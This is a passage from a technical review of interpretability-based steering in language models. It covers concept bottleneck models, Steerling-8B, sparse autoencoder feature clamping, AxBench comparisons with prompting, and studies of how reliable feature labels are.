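In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried to close this loophole. They added a bottleneck and a second channel to Llama 3 8B, an open model, and called the result a CB-LLM. During adversarial training, a small classifier learns to predict the concept from the second channel, while the channel learns to keep those predictions no better than chance. The researchers then discard the classifier.

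They trained one model on each of four datasets, using that dataset's classes as concepts. To steer a model, they set the requested concept's unit to 100 and the other concepts' units to 0, then generated 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier checked whether the text belonged to the requested class. Chance below is one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Chance | Steered correctly, no adversarial training | With adversarial training | Perplexity with it | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama |
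|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 57% | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 69% | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics, 4 classes | 25% | 52% | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 7% | 21% | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The units detected the right concept in at least 94% of test texts with or without adversarial training. The training made a difference only when the researchers set the units, which fits the earlier finding that a good detector can be a poor control. Perplexity doubled on Yelp, though Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity harmless because broken text scores around 500. The test used no prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model could stick to a user's subject while following a concept.

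One chatbot was given separate units for harmful requests and harmful answers, so that it could detect a harmful request without writing a harmful answer. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting the answer units produced the chosen kind of response 91% of the time.

A unit's name may not cover everything the unit responds to. In a related model that only classifies Yelp reviews, the researchers switched off the unit for "overpriced", and the model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as containing a complaint about price. For the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the unit had responded to something else.

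### Reserving a few numbers for named features

Adversarial training may not always be necessary. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, used a simpler design with no separate layer. They worked with Phi-3-Mini, a model whose hidden states have 3,072 numbers each, and reserved 16 of those numbers for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Training had two stages:

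1. Write the correct values into the reserved positions at every layer, high if the text needs the feature and zero if it doesn't, so that the model can learn to use them.
2. Stop supplying the values, and add a loss that grows with the squared difference between the model's own values and the correct ones.

The training data was 50,000 synthetic texts. A text could count as about dogs without containing the word "dog". For example, one prompt asked about the world's most popular domestic pet.

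Ye and Cui steered the model by overwriting the reserved numbers at every layer. Given the prompt "Tell me a funny story", the model normally wrote about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" and "dogs" on, it wrote about a dog named Rover, and with "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all on, it wrote about a dog that learns to code. These are selected samples, and Ye and Cui didn't measure how often steering worked.

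Ye and Cui measured whether the model kept copies of the features in its other 3,056 numbers. Linear classifiers trained on those numbers detected the five features with an average accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for classifiers trained on all the numbers in the original model. For finance, which had no reserved position, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. So the model had partly dropped its other copies, although nothing in the training required it to. They attribute this to a second copy taking up space the model could use for something else. But the copies were far from gone, and programming could still be detected from the other numbers with 93.2% accuracy.

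Reserving 16 numbers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.04 to 11.16, and reserving 128 raised it to 12.22. At that rate, a long list of concepts would raise perplexity substantially, and a list of more than 3,072 could not give each concept its own position.

### Steerling-8B: a model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs avoided this limit by giving each concept a direction in the hidden state instead of a fixed position, much as ordinary models give each token an embedding. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 33,732 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained with these concepts from the start.

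Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means it learns by filling in hidden tokens. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens, fills them in any order, and then moves on to the next block.

No existing list of concepts covered enough subjects, so the researchers built one from the training text:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, describing their subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags.
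2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers dropped the incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million tagged passages and used it to label the whole collection, about 11 billion passages.

About 33,600 of the resulting concepts describe content. Only about 80 describe tone, and these came from a separate, fixed list. The vocabulary therefore offers many more options for subject than for style.

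To check the names, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without seeing the concept's name. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and none in 17%. In a second round, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The labels on individual passages were less precise. A language model rated the relevance of labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is barely present.

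A label applies to a whole passage, so the concept loss can't require the concept at any particular word. Instead, it uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

p(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the unit's value at token t. If three tokens have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

### Splitting a prediction into concepts

At each token, Steerling divides the hidden state h into three parts:

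h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its unit's value. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. If W_y is the vector that converts a hidden state into the score of token y, then

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

A named concept with value kᵢ and direction Kᵢ contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the score. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each token, so that the list is short enough to inspect.

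The split is exact for any choice of directions, because ε is whatever is left over, so training has to make the split informative. Besides the concept loss, one loss makes the unnamed concepts cover what the named ones miss, and another penalises overlap between the two. Training also deletes part of ε at random, so that the model relies on it less.

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through the concepts by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions. Named and unnamed concepts together supplied 87.6% of the total before instruction tuning and 89.3% after. The remainder supplied the other 11 to 12%. The share passing outside the named concepts is larger because it also includes the unnamed ones, but this measure doesn't separate named from unnamed concepts.

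Ignoring signs can also make the remainder look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' share is (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 1) = 87.5%, almost the same as Steerling's average, but removing the remainder would halve the word's score from 2 to 1.

The researchers tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the share to 100%, but this harmed the model's abilities too much. Instruction tuning increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86 on the measure that training is meant to keep low. The split also covers only the last step of the computation, so it can show that "sport" made a word more likely, but not how the earlier layers produced "sport".

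### Steering Steerling

The researchers steer Steerling by adding a steering vector rather than setting a unit in the bottleneck. They take the concept's direction from the model's own weights, scale it to length 1, and add it at the blank positions, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The same strength would affect some concepts more than others, so they set it for each concept by dividing a fixed target by the most that the direction adds to any token's score at strength 1. If that amount is 0.5 and the target is 5, the strength is 10.

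Suppressing a concept takes more care. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" makes publishing words less likely, but it also makes unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because they happen to point in the opposite direction. When Steerling suppresses a concept in the final scores, it therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

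The researchers tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

| Version | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
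| First version, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the first version brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt, but produced much worse text. The units for roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that training had never included an added direction, so the model had not learned to respond to one.

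The further training included four short phases in which the researchers added concept directions while the model learned. The training rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. Scores improved, but the combined score was still slightly below what a plain description in the prompt had achieved with the first version of the model. Even in a model designed around named concepts, steering didn't clearly outperform a sentence naming the concept, although it takes no space in the prompt and its strength can be adjusted.

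### What the concepts cost

Before instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues put the gap at about 10% of the other models' average. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but nearly 16 points lower than OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling scored 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five other models.

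These comparisons can't isolate the performance loss caused by the concepts, because the models also differ in data and training. The researchers therefore trained series of smaller models with and without the concept layers. The performance loss from the layers did not appear to grow with scale, and larger models separated named from unnamed concepts better. The smallest models make this trend hard to judge, though, because concept layers account for 89% of the weights in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. The layers therefore handicap small models far more than large ones, which makes performance seem to improve faster with scale than it otherwise would.

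The list of concepts is fixed before training, as in conditional training. Researchers have adapted the basic design to other data, including protein sequences.

### Why a correct concept reading can produce nonsense

In a CB-LLM, each concept has one unit, which a user can set high. Other designs give each attribute a group of numbers, called a code, and people can't tell which numbers mean "negative". Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied how to find a code that works.

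Their model writes restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, cuisine, tense and the author's gender as labelled in the dataset. An encoder turns a review into a code of 32 numbers per attribute, and a linear classifier for each attribute checks that its 32 numbers encode the right value. An injector uses the whole code to rescale and shift the hidden states in a language model. During training, the model receives the code of a real review and learns to reproduce that review. In use, the system receives only a request such as "negative, male, American, present tense", so there is no review to encode.

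The obvious solution is to run the classifiers in reverse. Classifier inversion starts with a rough code and adjusts it until every classifier gives the requested value:

z* = the code z that minimises Σ loss(classifier_a(z_a), requested value_a)

Bing and Shao compared this with a small network that takes the four labels and predicts the average code of training reviews with those labels. Fitting this network after the main training took less than a minute, and using it requires no search.

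External classifiers then scored the generated reviews. Three attributes have two values and cuisine has five, so random text should average (50 + 50 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 42.5%. Training covered 39 of the 40 attribute combinations in one experiment and half of them in another.

| Model | Inversion, 39 seen combinations | Label network, 1 unseen combination | Inversion, unseen half | Label network, unseen half |
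|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 43.0% | 55.2% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9% | 61.5% | – | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3% | 64.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |

Inversion scored 41 to 47% on combinations the model had seen, close to chance. One of its reviews began "class class class" and continued with lists of children's classes. When a language model judged 20 samples from each method on the smallest GPT-2, it rated none of inversion's reviews fluent and all 20 of the label network's. Beforehand, the training measurements had looked normal, and the classifiers inside the model had detected the requested attributes in each code.

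The first two columns of results cover different combinations because the outside classifiers were unreliable on nonsense. They tended to label it "negative", "male" and "present", which matched three of the four attributes in the single unseen combination, "negative, male, American, present tense". Llama's output from inversion therefore averaged 64% despite a perplexity of about 1,180.

Testing on the unseen half is fairer, and there the label network led by 7 to 19 points. The three inversion models scored 48 to 53% on that half but only 35 to 40% on the seen half. Their average over both halves was 43 to 44%, about what one would expect if the request had no effect on the text, so their higher scores on the unseen half are not good evidence that inversion beat chance.

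### How far the codes had strayed

The cause is that the inversion formula has no safeguard to keep the code close to the codes of real texts. PPLM has safeguards against this weakness.

Bing and Shao measured how far each code lay from the codes of 4,000 training reviews, on a scale where a real review's code typically scores about 1. Codes from the label network scored 0.5 to 0.6. Codes from inversion scored 3.3 to 3.7, which put them 3 to 7 times as far away as codes that worked. In Llama, this distance made the injector change the hidden states about 40 times as much, on average, as it did for a real review's code. More searching didn't help. On GPT-2, nine combinations of step size and number of steps all gave 42 to 47%.

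If distance is the problem, keeping the search close to real codes should help. The researchers added a penalty that grows as a code moves away from the average training code. They also tried a version that pulls each attribute's numbers towards the average for the requested value, and a method that draws random codes from a learned distribution for the requested combination. These are the results on seen combinations:

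| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion, pulled towards the overall average | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Inversion, pulled towards averages for the requested values | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Random code from a learned distribution | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Label network | 67.7% | 81.7% |

On GPT-2, the penalty also cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. A different penalty, which applies only beyond two standard deviations from the average, raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points, so staying within the normal range helps even without a pull towards the centre. But even with the best penalties, inversion was still 7 points behind the label network on GPT-2 and 29 points behind on Llama.

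The label network also benefits from predicting average codes. A review's code reflects its wording and subject as well as its four attributes, and averaging removes much of this individual variation. In GPT-2 Medium, codes varied more among reviews with the same attributes (a standard deviation of 0.43 per number) than average codes varied between attribute combinations (0.33). On the smaller GPT-2, using the code of one real review gave 61.5% accuracy, while using the average code of 256 reviews gave 68.1%, almost the same as the label network's accuracy.

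An unseen combination has no reviews to average, so the network has to infer its code from other combinations. The inferred code beat the average code of the most similar seen combination by 3 to 10 points, but on GPT-2 Medium, the best published method for the same task still did better.

### How general the failure is

Inversion preserved some attributes better than others. On Amazon product reviews, inverted codes gave the right topic only 20% of the time (chance is 17%), but the right sentiment 73% of the time. The label network reached 74% for topic and 79% for sentiment.

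In a test using Llama 3 8B and Yelp reviews, with sentiment as the only attribute, inversion scored 50% with one classifier and 92% with the classifier from Sun and colleagues' study. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to that classifier's bias towards labelling broken text "positive". But it also labelled the text negative for 83% of the requests for negative reviews, so the text probably still carried some sentiment. The text was unusable, however, with a perplexity of 432 compared with 17 for codes from real reviews. With Sun and colleagues' classifier, the label network scored 96% and their own CB-LLM scored 95%.

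Bing and Shao limit their conclusion to models whose injector learned from an encoder's codes. They say a better penalty might still close the gap, and they can't explain why equally distant codes disturb some models much more than others. Their tests with several attributes used only English text and models of up to 3 billion parameters, and some results come from a single training run.

Sun and colleagues set the units in CB-LLM to 100 without causing a collapse, so extreme values don't cause one in every design. This is probably because the units feed directly into the token scores, where an unusual value changes which words are likely. Bing and Shao's injector instead changes every layer, and later layers can amplify the error.

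## Can readable features found inside a trained model steer it as well as a prompt?

Building named concepts into a model requires training it with them. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for concepts in a model that is already trained. The SAE represents each hidden state using a few active features. Researchers don't choose these features beforehand, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means.

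### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature values z, and the decoder turns those values into an approximation of the hidden state, x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction in the hidden state, so x̂ is the fixed vector b_dec plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The function σ sets low values to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own threshold and is active only if its value reaches that threshold.

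The developer trains the SAE on hidden states from a large amount of text, to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term makes the approximation accurate, and the second keeps the number of active features low. Each hidden state in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 3,584 numbers. Some of its SAEs have about 131,000 features, but only about ten are active at a typical token.

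Suppose the hidden state after "The soup was" is (2.1, 0.9), and an SAE has three features: "soup" with direction (1, 0), "complaint" with (0, 1) and "praise" with (0, −1). If the encoder gives them the values 2, 1 and 0, and b_dec is zero, the decoder returns (2, 1). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the two active features add another 0.02 to the loss.

The labels in this example came with the features, but a real SAE produces only numbers. The usual way to label a feature is to run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, has such labels for the Gemma Scope features.

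### Clamping a feature

To steer with a feature, an operator can clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value α while the model generates text. At each token, the software does the following:

1. Encode the hidden state, decode it again, and record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
2. Replace the feature's value, z_f, with α.
3. Decode the edited list, add e back, and pass the result to the next layer.

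Without the error term e, the model would lose everything the SAE did not capture, at every token. In the soup example, e is (0.1, −0.1). Clamping "praise" to 4 changes the decoder's output from (2, 1) to (2, −3), and adding e gives (2.1, −3.1).

The result is the same as adding 4 times the "praise" direction to the original hidden state. In general, if d_f is the feature's direction,

x_new = x + (α − z_f) · d_f

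So clamping adds a steering vector whose length depends on how active the feature already is. If the feature is inactive, the vector is α · d_f. An SAE's advantage over other sources of steering vectors is its large supply of ready-made directions with readable names.

### AxBench: 500 concepts against a prompt

Much of the evidence on whether these directions work comes from the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which tested steering at two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts per layer, drawn from Neuronpedia's list of SAE labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

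The test was to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) builds on AxBench's data, and one of its training examples pairs a request to list minor noble houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* with the concept "terms related to online gambling and casinos".

GPT-4o mini also judged the results. It rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well the response followed the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

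score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Two responses from a later study that used the same ratings show how the harmonic mean combines them. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave this response 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency. Its score was 0, because the harmonic mean counts as 0 whenever any rating is 0, while the ordinary average would be 1.

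For the methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. These are the average scores, with the two layers of each model combined:

| Method | What it uses | 2B model | 9B model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned edits to hidden states | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
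| Full fine-tuning | Changes to all weights | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small fine-tuned addition to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | The difference between average hidden states | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The feature with the concept's label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The feature that best detects the concept | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
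| LAT | The main direction among differences between texts | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
| PCA | The main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Probe | A linear classifier's weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| SSV | A vector trained to make texts with the concept likelier | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored highest and fine-tuning second, though the result for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts. SAE features scored well below both. Their average of 0.165 is equivalent to about one response in nine scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0. Prompting also gained most from the larger model, presumably because the 9-billion-parameter Gemma is better at following instructions.

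GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt for each concept, telling the Gemma model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. Some prompts also gave examples. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) followed the same procedure, with prompts averaging 93 tokens, and got a score of 1.079 on the 9-billion-parameter model, which supports the earlier prompting result.

AxBench did not test soft prompts, prefix tuning, or methods like PPLM and K-Steering that recompute a classifier's gradient during generation. Its ranking therefore does not show how those methods compare with a written prompt.

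Wu and colleagues steered with SAE features by adding the feature's direction at a fixed strength. When they clamped the feature instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is odd because the two operations are identical when the feature is inactive. The paper's clamping formula omits σ, the step that sets low values to zero. If the code also omitted it, inactive features would have had nonzero values, and the strength of the steering would have varied from token to token.

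Taking the concepts from the SAE's own list may have put the SAE at a disadvantage. The fine-tuned methods learned from texts about the concept named in the label, and the prompt described that concept, but the SAE could only produce whatever effect its feature had. If the label was wrong, the feature would score close to 0 no matter how well it steered towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the SAEs' low score.

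### Features that detect and features that steer

One remedy is to ignore the label and choose the feature that best detects the concept in the training texts. AxBench tested this method under the name SAE-A. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear classifier was even better at detection (0.940) but worse at steering (0.098).

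Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and list the 20 tokens whose scores the direction raises most. A feature's input score is high if the words that activate it are on this list, and its output score is high if turning the feature up after the neutral opening "In my experience," makes a token from the list much more likely.

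One input feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary". At moderate strength it hardly changed the model's story, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Among the sampled features, high input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

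The researchers then ran AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model using only features with high output scores:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in the original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, Arad and colleagues' set-up | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA in the original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt in the original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

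Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. Their scores were already higher before they removed any features, so part of the improvement came from other differences in their set-up. Filtering alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed concepts from the test, and the researchers did not recalculate the LoRA and prompting scores for the remaining concepts. An operator can use filtering to choose which features to try, but it doesn't help when the feature for the concept they want fails the filter.

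*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it. One reason may be that SAEs tend to split a concept among several similar features, so a ranking based on activity alone can miss useful ones.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

If bad labels were the problem, better ones should help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with words such as "baseball". They used 11 forums, on subjects including cooking, law, physics and sports, and matched features to tags as follows:

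1. Run Gemma 2 9B on the posts and record, for each feature, the share of each post's tokens at which it is active.
2. Treat the feature as predicting a tag when that share passes a threshold, and score how well the predictions match the users' tags. The score penalises false alarms heavily and adjusts for how common a tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with very low output scores on Arad and colleagues' measure.
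4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They clamped each selected feature at 20 different strengths and chose the best one separately for each pair. On several forums, the average score came close to AxBench's reported score for LoRA but was still well below the score for prompting. For example, with a "dinosaur" feature turned up, the model suggested dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, a response that scored 1.5.

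Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair to SAEs, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters when judging what SAEs reveal about a model, but not when choosing a way to generate text about a given topic, such as dinosaurs.

### What the changes contributed

The new method of choosing strengths probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept. The methods differ mainly in the number of responses per strength, which was five in AxBench and 15 in the later study. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as those reported in AxBench.

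Most of the gain seems to come from choosing features and labels together. The features that matched a Stack Exchange tag steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so some features are easier to steer with. Requiring a minimum output score made only a modest difference. This is a little surprising, because without that requirement the method selects features only by what activates them, which had been a poor guide to steering in AxBench. One possible reason is that a tag describes the subject of a whole post, while many Neuronpedia labels describe single words.

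The Stack Exchange labels are also easier targets than AxBench's concepts, which include "the word 'much' in various forms and contexts" and "punctuation marks, particularly semicolons and parentheses". Those are hard to work into an answer in a way a judge would notice. Prompting improved with the new labels too. LoRA would probably have improved as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its AxBench score instead of testing it on them. The "close to LoRA" result therefore compares SAE features on easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

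The method also labels at most 550 features per layer, less than half a percent of the total, because it uses no more than 50 pairs from each of 11 forums. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it, so the result may be specific to Gemma 2.

### Doubts about the AI judge

Several of the judge's ratings in Jørgensen and Hansen's study were too strict, evidently because it counted only the feature's label and not closely related ideas. A "training" feature made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and a "Spain" feature made it write a code comment in Spanish. A "cavalry" feature made it explain "The chicken is ready to eat" with a sentence about a hungry horse. The judge gave all three outputs 0 for the presence of the concept, which made their overall scores 0.

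Mistakes like these would hurt SAEs more than prompts, because a prompt names the concept and the model tends to use the same words. The researchers ran a small trial in which Danish undergraduates rated some responses more generously than GPT-4o mini did. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another, but the sample was too small to rule that out.

AxBench may also be biased because GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts and training examples and then judged the results. It may have given higher scores to responses that treated a concept the way its own text would, and the SAEs were not trained on its examples. But this bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 0.165 and 0.894.

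### Steering a few neurons

An SAE feature is sparse only in the SAE's own terms. Its direction usually changes nearly every number in the hidden state. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, skipped the SAE and looked for a small number of the model's own neurons to change. Here, a neuron is one number in the output of an attention head, and the chosen neurons can be in any layer. Their method, DSI, has four steps:

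1. Measure how much each neuron's average value differs between examples with and without the wanted behaviour.
2. Multiply each difference by a gradient that estimates the neuron's effect on the output, and pick the neurons with the largest results.
3. Adjust the selection and the strength of each neuron repeatedly, re-estimating the effects with the current changes in place.
4. Add the resulting amounts to those neurons whenever the model runs.

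Step 3 is necessary because changes interact. Suppose a model copies the number 3 and multiplies the two copies, giving 9. Adding 1 before the copying gives 4 × 4 = 16, a gain of 7. Adding 1 to one of the copies gives 4 × 3 = 12, a gain of 3. Doing both gives 5 × 4 = 20, a gain of 11, which is more than the separate gains' total of 10.

The researchers first tried DSI on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words, without telling the model what the task was. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. Changing 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available, gave average accuracies of 86 to 98% across three models and two kinds of task. The averages were 1 to 28% when they changed no neurons and 53 to 74% when they skipped step 3.

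Ernst and colleagues report that DSI performed about as well on AxBench as recent steering methods that change the whole hidden state, when DSI could change as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. About 1,000 neurons were enough for this. With 64, it scored lower, but still about as well as some older methods. Online gambling and casinos, one of the concepts that worked well, scored 0.92 with 256 neurons.

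These neurons have no labels, so an operator can read less from DSI than from an SAE. The overlap between different concepts' neurons does reveal some meaning. The researchers grouped 150 concepts that DSI had steered well on the 9-billion-parameter model by the neurons they shared. One group contained vulnerability, personal loss and distressing situations, and another contained churches, elections and political figures. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of interventions. Those neurons apparently help the model express almost any concept, so an operator could not use them to identify a particular one.

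Other results from 2026 also show that trained interventions can do much better than they first did on AxBench. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter" for each of 500 AxBench concepts on the 2-billion-parameter model, which steered nearly as well as LoRA. SSV, the trained steering vector in the original benchmark, had scored close to 0. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) combined sparse features with a gradient search and applied AxBench's ratings to six levels of thinking that teachers use to classify tasks. This method beat the other steering methods on five of the six levels, though sometimes narrowly (1.399 against 1.389 for "Evaluate").

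### Does a label predict what a feature does?

For transparency, whether an operator can predict a feature's effect from its name matters more than how high the feature scores. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on what activates a feature with labels based on how the feature affects the output. To write the output-based labels, they gave GPT-4o mini either the tokens that the feature's direction favours or the tokens whose scores changed most when they turned the feature up.

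The researchers tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced higher activity on average. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature turned up and two more sets with other, randomly chosen features turned up. A judge then tried to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

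Labels based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects usually did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both. Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time at best for features of the main hidden state, and 45 to 50% for features of the feed-forward layers. The test is also fairly easy, because a label only has to fit the feature better than two random alternatives. An operator would want to know what the feature will do to a particular text.

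It is useful to know both which text activates a feature and which words the feature makes more likely. For example, one feature is active in sentences about business and competition, and turning it up makes words about war more likely. Together, these suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An operator who had only a label like "business competition" would not expect the feature to produce words about war.

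The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, choosing only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one case where the labels had no clear relation, the input label was about notable places, organisations and events, and the output label was about self-reflection and purpose. The comparison left out labels that had failed a test, so agreement among all features is probably lower.

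Labels based on effects can also cover features that never became active in the collected text. These "dead" features make up as many as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens these features favour to write new inputs, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the main hidden state but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers.

### The same data, different features

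Even an accurate label can describe a feature that another SAE would not have. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, varying only the random numbers each SAE started from.

They paired every feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. On Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, the SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the proportion of unmatched features. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one still appeared in none of the others.

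Larger SAEs shared fewer features, but longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE, which limits activity with a different penalty, was more consistent. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

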